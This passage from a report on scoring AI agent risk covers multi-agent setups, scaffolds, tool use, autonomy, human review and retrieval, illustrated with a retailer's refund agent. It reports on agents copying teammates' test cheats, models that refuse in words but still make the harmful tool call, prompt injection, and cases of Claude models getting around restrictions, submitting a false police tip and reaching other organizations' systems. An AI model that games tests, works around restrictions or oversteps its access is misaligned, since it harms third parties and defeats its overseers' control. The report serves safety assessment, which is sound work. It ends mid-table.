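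Across ten such comparisons, the odds ratio was 119. Taken at face value, a modifier of that size would raise an unsafe rate of 1% to 55% and one of 4% to 83%, so the base score would hardly matter.

The two studies' results are compatible because their setups differed. Gringras's critic sent back criticism, while Vaid's record contained working code for the forbidden solution and a sign that the system approved of it. Vaid's honest agents were also bound to fail the test, which gave the others a reason to look for a way around it. Both setups would count as "multi-agent" on a form, but Gringras's needs a modifier of about 1 and Vaid's needs one above 100.

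Vaid added an AI reviewer that approved only 1 of 172 cheats, a failure rate that would earn good credit in layer of protection analysis. Cheating still spread, and 59 of 172 agents cheated after seeing a cheat in the record, nearly always one labeled "rejected". The reviewer kept bad code from being accepted, but other agents could still read it and copy the idea. Deleting rejected work from the record might help more than improving the reviewer.

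Small changes to the text also had big effects here. A single agent with an empty record cheated in 4 of 68 cases, but in 30 of 68 when told that code passing the visible tests is accepted. A warning from an honest agent about the faulty test cut cheating sharply, but 82% still cheated after a warning if the record already contained an accepted cheat.

When one accepted cheat was visible, gpt-4.1 cheated in 86% of cases, up from 9%, and gpt-5.6-terra in 58%, up from 17%, while Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. Not every Claude model is this resistant. In an experiment by Hu and colleagues that Vaid cites, Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

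All of Vaid's tasks were programming problems with one faulty test, and in most experiments Vaid planted the first cheat. The 94% is therefore the rate after an accepted cheat appears. A company would also need to know how often accepted cheats appear in its own system.

### Task success and weak test scaffolds

Scaffolds also change what a model can do. In 2023, Davidson and colleagues reviewed early evidence on tools, prompting methods, scaffolds and other additions made after training. They expressed each gain as the increase in training compute that would have produced the same improvement. Most gains matched more than a fivefold increase, and some matched more than a twentyfold increase.

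More recent measurements of the effect of scaffolds vary widely. *From Question Answering to Task Completion*, a 2026 survey, reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved between 33.6% and 53.6% of coding tasks depending on the scaffold. For Claude Opus 4 and 4.5, the range was 73.2% to 77.6%, which suggests that stronger models depend less on the software around them. But *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports a bigger gap for Opus 4.5 on SWE-bench Pro, a harder coding test, where the model scored 45.9% with a standard scaffold and 55.4% with Anthropic's Claude Code. *Mingbird* (2026) cites a preregistered study by Starace in which scaffolds changed a single model's score on GAIA, a test for general assistants, by up to 28 points.

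A scaffold can explain little of the variance in success and still make a useful difference. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), differences between tasks explain 32% of the variance, the model 2.7% and the scaffold 0.3%. If two scaffolds are equally common and about half of all attempts succeed, 0.3% corresponds to a gap of about 5.5 percentage points. The scaffold had a larger effect on the number of tokens (the pieces of text that models process) used. The model Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task under one scaffold and 2.6 million under another.

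More elaborate scaffolds don't reliably help, either. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) compared a minimal scaffold with three alternatives on 58 chains of coding tasks. None of the alternatives raised the success rate of any of the four models, and the rate clearly fell in five of the twelve comparisons. One model, GLM-5.3-Flash, also broke protected tests in 36% to 62% of chains under the alternatives, compared with 26% under the minimal scaffold.

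Whether a scaffold changes the ranking of models depends on the test. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measured how well rankings agree across scaffolds, with 1 meaning perfect agreement. Agreement was 0.85 on one benchmark and 0.15 on a web-browsing benchmark, though the second figure is very uncertain. The difference may depend partly on how much of the work the scaffold does. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) found that differences between models disappear when the scaffold performs every critical step.

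A weak scaffold makes a model look less capable than it is, because the scaffold's failures are counted as the model's. Suppose a job has 30 steps and the scaffold has a 2% chance of mishandling each one, for example by cutting off a long file. The scaffold will handle all 30 steps correctly only 55% of the time, so a model that would otherwise succeed in 80% of attempts scores 44%. Real tests have faults like this. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, two scaffolds gave the agent a different version of a program from the one the grader used, which made the grader crash, and 13 attempts were lost.

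This matters most when a company's safety case rests on what a model can't do, such as breaking into a network. A model that succeeds in a test has the ability, but one that fails may only have failed because the scaffold was poor, and an attacker could build a better one. Testers should use the best scaffold they can find and treat the result as a lower bound. The retailer has a smaller version of this problem. If its test agent often formats payment requests wrongly, fraudulent refunds will fail along with legitimate ones, and the unsafe rate will rise when an engineer fixes the bug.

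### Refusing in words and acting anyway

Tools can raise the unsafe rate by changing how the model behaves or by letting the same behavior have wider effects.

Several 2026 studies compared what models write with what they do. *Mind the GAP* (2026) counted cases in which a model refused a harmful request in its text but made the forbidden tool call anyway. When the system prompt encouraged tool use, GPT-5.2 did this in 211 of the 266 cases where it refused in text. Prompts that stressed safety reduced the mismatch but did not eliminate it. In *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026), 33.6% of models' harmful tool calls were followed by a written refusal in the same turn.

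*Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) tested five models on 2,304 prompts to see whether refusals in chat carry over to tool calls. In the worst cases, models went ahead with 66% of the requests they had refused in chat. In four of the five models, an internal signal associated with refusal was weaker when the model was choosing an action. Restoring the signal reversed only a minority of the unsafe calls in four of the models, so something else about having tools must also contribute.

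The percentages from these three studies have different denominators (written refusals, harmful calls and requests refused in chat), so their average would not be meaningful. To illustrate the last one, suppose the retailer's assistant refuses 95 of 100 fraudulent refund requests in chat. If the agent version pays 66% of those 95, plus the 5 it never refused, its unsafe rate is 68%, an odds ratio of about 40 relative to chat. If it pays only 10% of the 95, its unsafe rate is about 15%, even though the chat score is still 95 out of 100.

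A test of an agent should score its tool calls as well as its reply. Retraining the model is less dependable. *Before Retrieval Begins* reports that training on text refusals sometimes carried over to tool calls, but it made two models stop using the tool for harmless requests.

A company can know whether tool access makes its model more or less safe without publishing measurements like these. NDTV reported in February 2026 that Anthropic said Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 were more susceptible to harmful misuse when operating a computer through its graphical interface.

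Tools also expose the model to text in which strangers can plant instructions. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, treat this attack, called *prompt injection*, as a way around authorization, because the agent uses the customer's or company's authority to carry out an order that neither gave. In published tests, the share of attempts that succeed ranges from almost none to most, depending on the model, its defenses and the attacker's persistence. An attack that works 1% of the time has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent attempts. An injection rate is therefore useful as a modifier only when the number of attempts is given with it.

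### Wider reach

Surapani and colleagues separate low-risk reads, such as looking up an order, from high-consequence writes, such as sending a message or starting a payment. This distinction helps in judging a tool's reach. They cite a count of 177,436 publicly available agent tools created between November 2024 and February 2026, a growing share of which take actions.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 9, 2026) described several cases in which models acted on real websites, some run by US government agencies. In one, Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. It landed on a page about an unsolved murder and submitted a made-up tip through the Philadelphia police's form. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip*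 (2026), Claude's instructions prohibited logging in, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but did not prohibit submitting forms.

In a chat test, the same invented tip would have counted as a writing exercise. It became a problem because the model could submit it on a live site. The harm was small because the website marked the tip as spam, but Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police knew nothing about it until Anthropic told them more than two months later.

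The October report gives examples rather than a rate, so it can't be used to calculate a modifier. A test by the UK's AI Security Institute does provide a rate. The institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network and deliberately left internet access on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organizations in 9 of 43 runs, or 21% (95% confidence interval of about 11% to 35%). The model was doing hacking exercises without its usual cyber safeguards, so the retailer shouldn't apply this rate to an agent that issues refunds.

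The retailer can estimate its own figure by measuring separately what the agent attempts and what the system allows. It connects the agent to a copy of the payment system, runs the test cases and counts attempts to send money to the wrong account. Then it checks which of those attempts the real permissions would allow. If the agent tries this in 1% of cases but the payment system refunds only the card used for the purchase, none of the attempts succeed. The 1% is still worth recording because it becomes the rate of misdirected payments if somebody later loosens the rule.

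This calculation assumes that the restriction holds, but an agent may look for a way past it. Anthropic attributes most of the October cases to what it calls "persistence", in which Claude can't finish a task as given and "works around a restriction instead of stopping". For instance, Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, and used link-shortening services to get around limits on its tool for fetching web pages. A test of reach therefore has to include tasks that the agent can't complete with the permissions it has.

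The description of a test's restrictions can also be wrong. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during security tests. The test instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the open internet. Anthropic first searched roughly 141,000 transcripts and found three of the cases. It missed the fourth because it had overlooked a set of transcripts with internet access. Testers should therefore try the connections to find out what an agent can reach, instead of relying on the setup document.

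## Setting the adjustment for autonomy and human review

Permissions limit what an agent can reach, but within those limits, the last safeguard against a bad action is often a person who has to approve it. Autonomy is how much the system does before that person reviews its actions, so an adjustment for autonomy also has to account for the review.

### Autonomy levels

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without its user, and names five levels after the user's role. PPC Land's *OECD maps what agentic AI actually is* describes the OECD's four degrees of "action autonomy". *Recursive Governance* (Narayanan and Nagaraj, 2026) offers a third scale, written for financial institutions.

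| Step | Feng and colleagues | OECD | Narayanan and Nagaraj |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator: the user directs the work | None: a person must act on the output | A person approves every action |
| 2 | Collaborator: user and agent share the work | Low: the system acts if a person agrees | Actions go ahead after a timeout unless a person steps in |
| 3 | Consultant: the agent leads and asks for advice | Medium: the system acts unless a person objects | A person reads the logs daily |
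| 4 | Approver: the agent asks only in specified risky cases | High: the system acts without a person | Exceptions go to a person; routine actions don't |
| 5 | Observer: the user only watches | | Nobody reviews individual actions |

The levels don't correspond from one scale to another. The retailer's refund agent, which looks up orders freely but needs staff approval to pay, is at level 4 of 5 on the first scale and at the second-lowest of four degrees on the second. On the third it could be a 1 or a 4, depending on whether looking up an order counts as an action. The same name can also refer to different levels, as "consultant" and "collaborator" do in the scales that Lassiter and Bent compare. In the pilot of a survey of programmers for *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026), participants found Feng and colleagues' five options slow and difficult to interpret,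 so the researchers replaced them with a plain scale from close supervision to independent work.

A bigger problem is that an autonomy level describes a setting without measuring how much harm that setting causes or prevents. Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design decision, separate from capability. Their example agent has the same model, tools and computer at all five levels, and only the user's role changes. Two companies could both run level 4 agents, one with approvers who stop 70% of bad actions and the other with approvers who stop 5%. Liu and colleagues nevertheless convert the levels directly into risk tiers in their ARC framework, with levels 1 and 2 as low risk, 3 and 4 as medium, and 5 as high.

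Measuring the effect of a level requires running the same agent on the same cases at two levels and counting the harmful actions that take effect at each. None of the three scales includes such a comparison. Instead of relying on the level, an assessor can find out how many actions the agent takes between reviews and what share of failures the reviewers stop.

### How long agents run before someone steps in

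*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) measured how long turns lasted when people used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. A turn runs from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes in autumn 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell somewhat.

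Users gave Claude more autonomy as they gained experience. Newer users let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each action to watching and stepping in when necessary, which may be right. But the interruption rate is a poor measure of how many dangerous actions users stop, because the most common reasons for interrupting were that Claude lacked technical context or needed correcting (32%) and that it was slow, stuck or excessive (17%).

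These figures predate a large change to Claude Code. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), new sessions on its main subscription plans have started in "auto mode" since August 14, 2026, unless the user had chosen another default. In this mode, a classifier, a model that sorts actions into safe and risky, checks each action in place of the user. Claude Code returns to manual approval if the classifier blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session. In Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, one customer described an agent that worked from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m.

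For agents that other companies build on its models, Anthropic estimated that 73% of tool calls had a human in the loop in some way. The share fell from 87% for the simplest tasks to 67% for complex ones. Claude classified each tool call on its own, without seeing any review that happened later in the customer's system.

Steps are a better unit than minutes for estimating risk, because each step is a chance to fail. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites Pan and colleagues' study of 86 deployed systems, 68% of which ran for at most ten steps before someone intervened.

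### How risk grows with unreviewed actions

If each action fails with probability *q*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one failure in *n* actions is

1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*

Suppose the retailer's agent takes ten actions to handle a refund request and each has a 0.4% chance of being unsafe. The chance of at least one unsafe action is then 3.9% per request, close to the base score of 4%. If the agent handles ten requests before anyone reviews its work, it takes 100 actions, and the chance that at least one is unsafe rises to 33%. Someone would have to review its work at least every 26 actions to keep that chance below 10%, and at least every two actions to keep it below 1%.

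Real failures tend to cluster. Suppose that all of the agent's failures happen in 5% of its runs, perhaps those in which a customer sends a confusing document, and that 8% of actions fail in those runs. The average is still 0.4% per action, but the chance of at least one failure in a run is lower:

| Unreviewed actions in a run | Chance of a failure, if independent | Chance of a failure, if clustered | Average failures per run |
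|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.004 |
| 10 | 3.9% | 2.8% | 0.04 |
| 100 | 33% | 5.0% | 0.4 |
| 1,000 | 98% | 5.0% | 4 |

Clustering concentrates the same total number of failures in fewer runs. With 100 actions per run, the 5% of runs that go wrong contain about eight failures each. An assessor who knows only the 0.4% failure rate per action can't tell which column applies, so testers should also record failures per run.

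Errors can also make later errors worse. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* separates repeated exposure, which the formula above covers, from several other processes. In "contamination", the agent keeps a wrong result and reuses it. In a "cascade", one error influences several later events. "Drift" is a growing departure from the goal, plan or policy, and "external impact" covers consequences that remain after someone restores the system. If the retailer's agent misreads a currency, saves the mistake in its notes and consults them for the next 40 refunds, a single error produces 40 wrong payments. This makes the first error more severe without making it more likely. A failure rate measured on isolated actions from a clean start may also be too low for the 80th action of a long run.

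### The credit for review

If *p* is the unsafe rate without review, *r* the share of actions that a person reviews and *c* the share of failures that reviewers catch, then

remaining rate = *p* × (1 − *r* × *c*)

If *p* is 4% and reviewers catch 70% of failures (slightly fewer than the three in four assumed earlier), reviewing every action lowers the failure rate to 1.2%, and reviewing a fifth of the actions lowers it to 3.4%. The modifiers are therefore 0.3 and 0.86. They multiply the rate rather than the odds because review removes a share of the failures.

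Both inputs are easy to get wrong. Strictly, *r* is the share of failures that reach a reviewer. It equals the share of actions reviewed only if the company picks those actions at random. If the retailer sends staff the most doubtful fifth of actions and that fifth contains 60% of the failures, the remaining failure rate is 2.3% instead of 3.4%. The remaining rate therefore depends heavily on how well the system flags its own doubtful cases. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without help differed by 0.3 points. To reach the same 76% reliability, one needed people to review 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%.

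A failure counts towards the catch rate, *c*, only if the reviewer both notices and stops it. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) makes the general point that a permission interface is useful only when it changes what the agent executes. If staff notice 80% of bad refunds, but one in eight of those is still paid because the agent finds another route, the catch rate is 70%.

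The formula also treats *r* and *c* as separate settings, but they may change together. Wu and colleagues surveyed 203 programmers who use coding agents about 11 kinds of work and seven kinds of agent action. In 48 of the 77 combinations, programmers who gave agents more autonomy also approved actions without close review more often. These programmers showed no sign of compensating with extra safeguards. An assessor who lowers *r* for a more autonomous deployment should therefore not assume that *c* stays the same. This dependence also makes it harder to combine modifiers.

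### How many errors people catch

The largest test also produced the lowest overall catch rate. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a purpose-built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behavior. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one, and 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. As a protective layer, these reviewers failed 86% of the time, whereas process engineers conventionally assume a failure rate of at least 10% for an operator responding to an alarm.

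Anthropic was arguing for replacing manual approval with its own classifier, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers also had nothing of their own at stake, and a developer reviewing a command that would delete a live database might take more care. Still, a clearly dangerous command should be easier to spot than a subtle one, and people who know they are being evaluated usually try harder.

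The classifier let 116 of the commands through, and the testers caught six of these, or 5%. They would have caught about 16 if they had caught these commands at the same rate as the rest. Adding a human approver to the classifier would have raised the share of blocked commands from 89% to 89.6%.

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 programmers six tasks each to do with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that passed the visible checks. Participants were told that these checks covered only basic functions. They fixed the defect in 28 of 71 usable cases, or 39%. The rate ranged from 8% on the hardest task to 75% on the easiest, so there was no single catch rate for code review even within one experiment.

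People also miss many errors when they check agents that browse the web. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) asked 12 employees of a technology company to judge answers an agent had already produced. The employees handled wrong answers correctly 39% to 65% of the time, depending on how the screen presented the agent's work. The tasks also differed between displays, which could explain some of that gap.

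*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

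Wrong AI advice can also leave people less accurate than no advice, as it did in a simulated diagnosis study of 223 health professionals described in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*. Correct advice reportedly made an accurate decision ten times as probable, but that factor must refer to the odds unless accuracy without AI was below 10%.

Human review can also work well. *For the record*, a review of software that writes clinical notes, reports that human checking cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%, a reduction of about 88%. Errors were common in those notes, so checking was obviously worthwhile, and misheard words are often easy to spot because they make no sense. Omissions are harder to find because the reviewer has to notice that something is missing.

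Suppose staff reviewed every action of the retailer's agent with each of these catch rates:

| Reviewers | Share caught | 4% becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's testers, after 50 or more prompts | 5% | 3.8% |
| Anthropic's testers, overall | 13.6% | 3.5% |
| Radiologists, inexperienced to very experienced | 20% to 46% | 3.2% to 2.2% |
| Dissanayake and colleagues' programmers | 39% | 2.4% |
| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' participants | 39% to 65% | 2.4% to 1.4% |
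| Reviewers of speech-recognition notes | 88% | 0.5% |

The remaining rates differ by a factor of almost eight, though the deployment form would have "human review: yes" in every row. None of these catch rates comes from people approving refunds, so the retailer can't use one of them as is.

### Why catch rates vary

The rarity of errors is probably the most awkward influence on the catch rate, because it makes that rate depend on the base score. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) considers a draft in which checking all nine lines takes 27 minutes and a missed error wastes ten hours. Checking everything saves time on average only if more than 27/600, or 4.5%, of drafts contain an error. In an experiment with AI reviewers that were given the error rate, 96% of reviews checked either nothing or all nine lines, and reviewers switched from nothing to everything somewhere between error rates of 2%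 and 5%. Those that checked every line caught every error.

The experiment isn't direct evidence about people, but anyone whose time costs money faces the same trade-off. In the extreme case, a reviewer checks all the output of a model with a 5% error rate and no errors remain, but checks none of the output of a model with a 2% error rate, so all of its errors remain. A catch rate measured on one model therefore can't safely be reused for a more reliable one. Experiments with people may also overstate the catch rate in daily work, because errors are frequent in the experiments. The agent's code was silently wrong in a third of Dissanayake and colleagues' tasks, and the suggestions in the mammogram study were wrong for 12 of the last 40 cases.

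Workload also affects how much reviewers catch. Anthropic's testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, a decline that Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls "approval fatigue". In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they found the silent defect and 5.8 minutes where they missed it. Some of the extra time presumably went into fixing the defect, so the gap doesn't prove that slower reviewers catch more.

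An obvious failure makes people more careful, but perhaps not for long. In a study by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants caught a silent defect in 12 of 24 cases when it came immediately after a task with a visible failure, but in only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The samples are small, but the results suggest that a reminder at the start of a shift won't do much for the rest of the day.

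Knowing the subject helps reviewers more than being familiar with AI. Beginners in Python fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%, while experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. Awareness of the dangers doesn't guarantee careful review. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 70% of respondents who knew of a security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of the others. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how long and how often people had used agents.

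Better displays have had mixed results. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found that people were least accurate with a flowchart of the agent's process, because they accepted wrong answers when the steps looked reasonable. The best display listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The researchers built an interface based on that display and tested it on 12 people, who found errors faster but were not meaningfully more accurate, and were more confident about the errors they missed.

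Human review may work better if reviewers don't see the AI's answer first. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people answered 122 questions on which the AI had low confidence. Seeing the AI's top two answers improved their accuracy when the AI was right but gave no meaningful gain when it was wrong. Answering sub-questions without seeing the AI's answers didn't produce this imbalance. The retailer could similarly ask staff to decide from the order record whether a refund is due before showing them the agent's proposal.

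### Interpreting a 97% approval rate

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many click through reflexively, but acknowledges that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. Careful reviewers would approve those too, so the high approval rate is weak evidence of reflexive clicking. If 0.4% of requests are harmful, 10,000 requests include 40 harmful ones, and a reviewer who rejected only those would approve 99.6%. Users who approve 97% reject 300 requests, which could include all 40 harmful ones or none.

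The same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, so they evidently read some of what it shows them. But people can reject a plan because they prefer another approach, so the rejection rate doesn't measure their attention to danger.

Asking reviewers how careful they are isn't much use. In the survey reported in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), 47.7% of software practitioners believed they read permission requests carefully and 33.6% said they skim them. Wu and colleagues found that even among programmers who carefully review most or all of an agent's code, 61% often approve some type of action without close review. Reviewers' confidence is also a poor guide. In a study by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of the cases where they had missed a defect.

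A rejection rate that is no higher for harmful requests than for harmless ones would be better evidence of poor review. A reviewer who rejects 3% of requests at random catches 3% of the harmful ones. Approvals that arrive faster than anyone could read the request would also suggest poor review, as would harmful actions found in a later audit of approved requests.

Anthropic ran a similar audit of sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model classified 6.3% of the manually approved sessions as containing a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of auto-mode sessions. People chose their own mode and tasks, and the sample included only flagged sessions, so the gap can't be attributed entirely to the method of approval.

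The most direct method is to plant known bad requests and count how many the reviewers stop. If the retailer's staff catch 70 of 100 planted refunds, the 95% confidence interval for the catch rate is about 60% to 78%, and the 4% falls to between 0.9% and 1.6%. The planted cases should be rare, since frequent ones would keep staff unusually alert. At one planted case per 100 requests, the test takes 10,000 requests, or about five weeks at 100,000 requests a year. The payment system must block any planted refund that staff approve.

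### Approval beforehand and audit afterwards

Everything so far credits review that happens before an action takes effect. An audit the next morning doesn't lower the unsafe rate at all, because the failures have already happened. It can only limit how long the harm lasts and repair some of it. If *v* is the share of caught failures that the company can undo, the rate of lasting failures is

*p* × (1 − *v* × *r* × *c*)

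If the retailer audits every refund, catches 70% of the bad ones and can recover the money in 90% of those cases, the agent still pays 4% wrongly, but only 1.5% stay unrecovered. If the agent has emailed one customer's address to another, *v* is zero and even a thorough audit does not reduce the rate of unrecovered failures. A timeout like the one on Narayanan and Nagaraj's second level counts as prior review only for the actions that someone examines in time. If staff open 30% of requests before the timeout and catch 70% of the failures among them, the failure rate falls only from 4% to 3.2%.

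Checking the finished product can also miss what the agent did while producing it. Wu and colleagues point out that a command can delete data, or a file read can expose secrets, without leaving a trace in the resulting code. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that reviewing outputs alone can't reliably catch such errors and that people need to supervise agents while they run.

Supervising every step would bring back the fatigue problem, so one compromise is to require approval only for irreversible actions. Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of the tool calls it sampled appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, an agent would request approval eight times in 1,000 actions, which leaves time to read each request. However, the estimate relied on Claude's judgment of isolated tool calls, and nearly half of them were in software engineering, where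 restoring an earlier version is often easy. A refund agent would probably have a higher share of irreversible actions.

The remaining 99.2% would then depend on later audits, which require a record of what the agent did. Only 20% of Wu and colleagues' respondents reported logging or auditing agent actions.

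## Setting the adjustment for retrieval

One reason companies connect models to their documents is that staff can approve refunds faster if the agent shows them the rule it relied on. In retrieval, a search component uses the question to pick a few passages from a collection, by matching words or by comparing meanings numerically. The software then adds those passages to the model's prompt, and the model writes its answer. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024), in *Hallucination-Free?*, liken this to an open-book exam.

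It seems natural to expect retrieval to make a model's answers safer. A model that can read the returns policy doesn't have to guess what it says, and harmless documents shouldn't give it anything dangerous to repeat. The legal publisher LexisNexis even advertised "hallucination-free" citations.

Retrieval changes how often a model gets facts wrong, how often it goes along with requests it should refuse, and how often it reads text written to manipulate it. Retrieval can raise some of these rates while lowering others, so each needs its own modifier.

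### Factual errors

Magesh and colleagues put about 200 legal questions to three commercial research tools in 2024. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support it. The tools hallucinated in 17% to 33% of answers. *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) gives a rate of 43% for GPT-4 without retrieval. The odds ratios for hallucination, relative to GPT-4, are therefore about 0.27 to 0.65, but they compare whole products, which may differ in more than retrieval. A tool can also hallucinate less often by giving fewer complete answers. Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated about half as often as Westlaw's tool, but gave incomplete answers to more than 60% of the questions.

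*HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) isolated the effect of search by running the same models with and without it on deliberately hard questions. The table gives the share of claims that were hallucinated or, for coding, the share of responses with an invented package or function.

| Subject | Opus 4.5 | With search | Odds ratio | GPT-5.2 Thinking | With search | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
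| Legal cases | 44.8% | 33.0% | 0.61 | 33.5% | 35.6% | 1.10 |
| Research papers | 84.0% | 29.6% | 0.08 | 75.3% | 52.6% | 0.36 |
| Medical guidelines | 85.6% | 29.2% | 0.07 | 74.0% | 48.8% | 0.33 |
| Coding | 25.7% | 29.0% | 1.18 | 32.2% | 15.8% | 0.40 |
| Average | 60.0% | 30.2% | 0.29 | 53.8% | 38.2% | 0.53 |

The two increases are small enough to be chance. Even so, search cut the odds of an error by more than 90% in some subjects and did little or nothing in others, so the averages are poor modifiers for any particular deployment. Outside coding, models in the test also had to cite a source for each factual claim, which is hard to do from memory. An assistant that doesn't have to cite anything would probably gain less from search.

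Both companies have since released newer models, but newer models don't always make fewer errors of this kind. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites a study of eight generations of ChatGPT models in which the rate of hallucinated citations did not consistently fall.

The search component matters too, in ways that are hard to predict. Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026), in *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, tested eight combinations of search method and model on the EU's data protection law (GDPR) and a national civil code. ("RAG" stands for retrieval-augmented generation.) Between 8% and 48% of answers contained at least one claim that the evidence contradicted or did not support. They then tried six of the combinations on 142 new questions written by a legal expert. These are the results for the two GPT models:

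| Model and law | Benchmark, word search | Benchmark, meaning search | Expert's questions, word search | Expert's questions, meaning search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, GDPR | 30.9% | 20.1% | 18.3% | 4.2% |
| GPT-5, GDPR | 20.1% | 36.2% | 22.5% | 18.3% |
| GPT-4, civil code | 15.5% | 9.5% | 9.9% | 8.5% |
| GPT-5, civil code | 8.3% | 22.0% | 33.8% | 25.4% |

On the benchmark, searching by meaning helped GPT-4 and hurt GPT-5. On the expert's questions, GPT-5 no longer did better with word search, and its error rate with word search on the civil code was four times as high. Das and colleagues conclude that the main trends carried over. That is fair for Llama 3, the weakest model, but not for the combination that had looked best. The study had no condition without retrieval, so it gives error rates but not modifiers.

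The hallucination rate also depends on whether it is measured per claim or per answer. With word search on the GDPR benchmark, GPT-5 hallucinated only 1.5% of its claims, but its answers averaged 18 claims each, so 20.1% of answers contained at least one hallucination.

Another condition is whether the collection contains the answer. *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (2026) tested models on facts that were present in a closed set of documents and facts that were not. DeepSeek-V3.1 correctly answered 95.1% of the questions about facts in the documents but invented answers to 17.3% of the questions about missing facts. Across the models listed, the rate of invented answers ranged from 2.1% to 38.8%.

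If the retailer's assistant performed like DeepSeek-V3.1 and 5% of customers' questions had no answer in the help pages, it would mishandle about 5.5% of questions. That would rise to 9.9% if 40% had no answer. Writing the missing help pages could therefore help as much as changing the model.

### Supported answers and true answers

Suppose the retailer cut its returns period from 60 days to 30 but left an old help page online. If an assistant finds that page and tells a customer "60 days", its answer is false but fully supported by its source. The answer would pass a test of grounding and fail a test of accuracy. The reverse happens when a model gives a correct answer but cites an unrelated page.

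Legal tools make subtler versions of the first mistake. In an example from Magesh and colleagues, Lexis+ AI linked to a real case that was still good law, but relied on the case's description of an abortion-rights standard that the Supreme Court had overruled in 2022. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that a cited source must both exist and support the claim for the relevant place, date and court.

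Search helps models cite real sources much more than it helps them report those sources correctly. On Fan and colleagues' research questions, search cut GPT-5.2 Thinking's rate of wrong references from 28.1% to 6.4%, but the cited source still failed to support the claim 51.6% of the time, down from 73.8%. One reason is that many papers are PDFs, which the models could not open from the search results. A person who checks only that a link works will miss most of these errors.

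*The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) scores grounding, search and stored knowledge separately, and also averages them with an image-based test into one overall score. The retailer should use the component score closest to its own system. If its assistant reads only help pages, that is the grounding score, and someone has to check separately that the pages are up to date.

### Requests the model should refuse

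The surprising result is that harmless documents can make a model more willing to answer harmful questions. An, Zhang and Dredze (2025), in *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, put 5,592 harmful questions to 11 models, with and without five paragraphs from Wikipedia. Two AI judges found harmful answers in only 5.3% of the retrieved sets. The share of unsafe responses still rose markedly for eight of the models. Five of the 11 show the range:

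| Model | Unsafe without retrieval | Unsafe with harmless documents | Unsafe with harmful documents | Odds ratio, harmless documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
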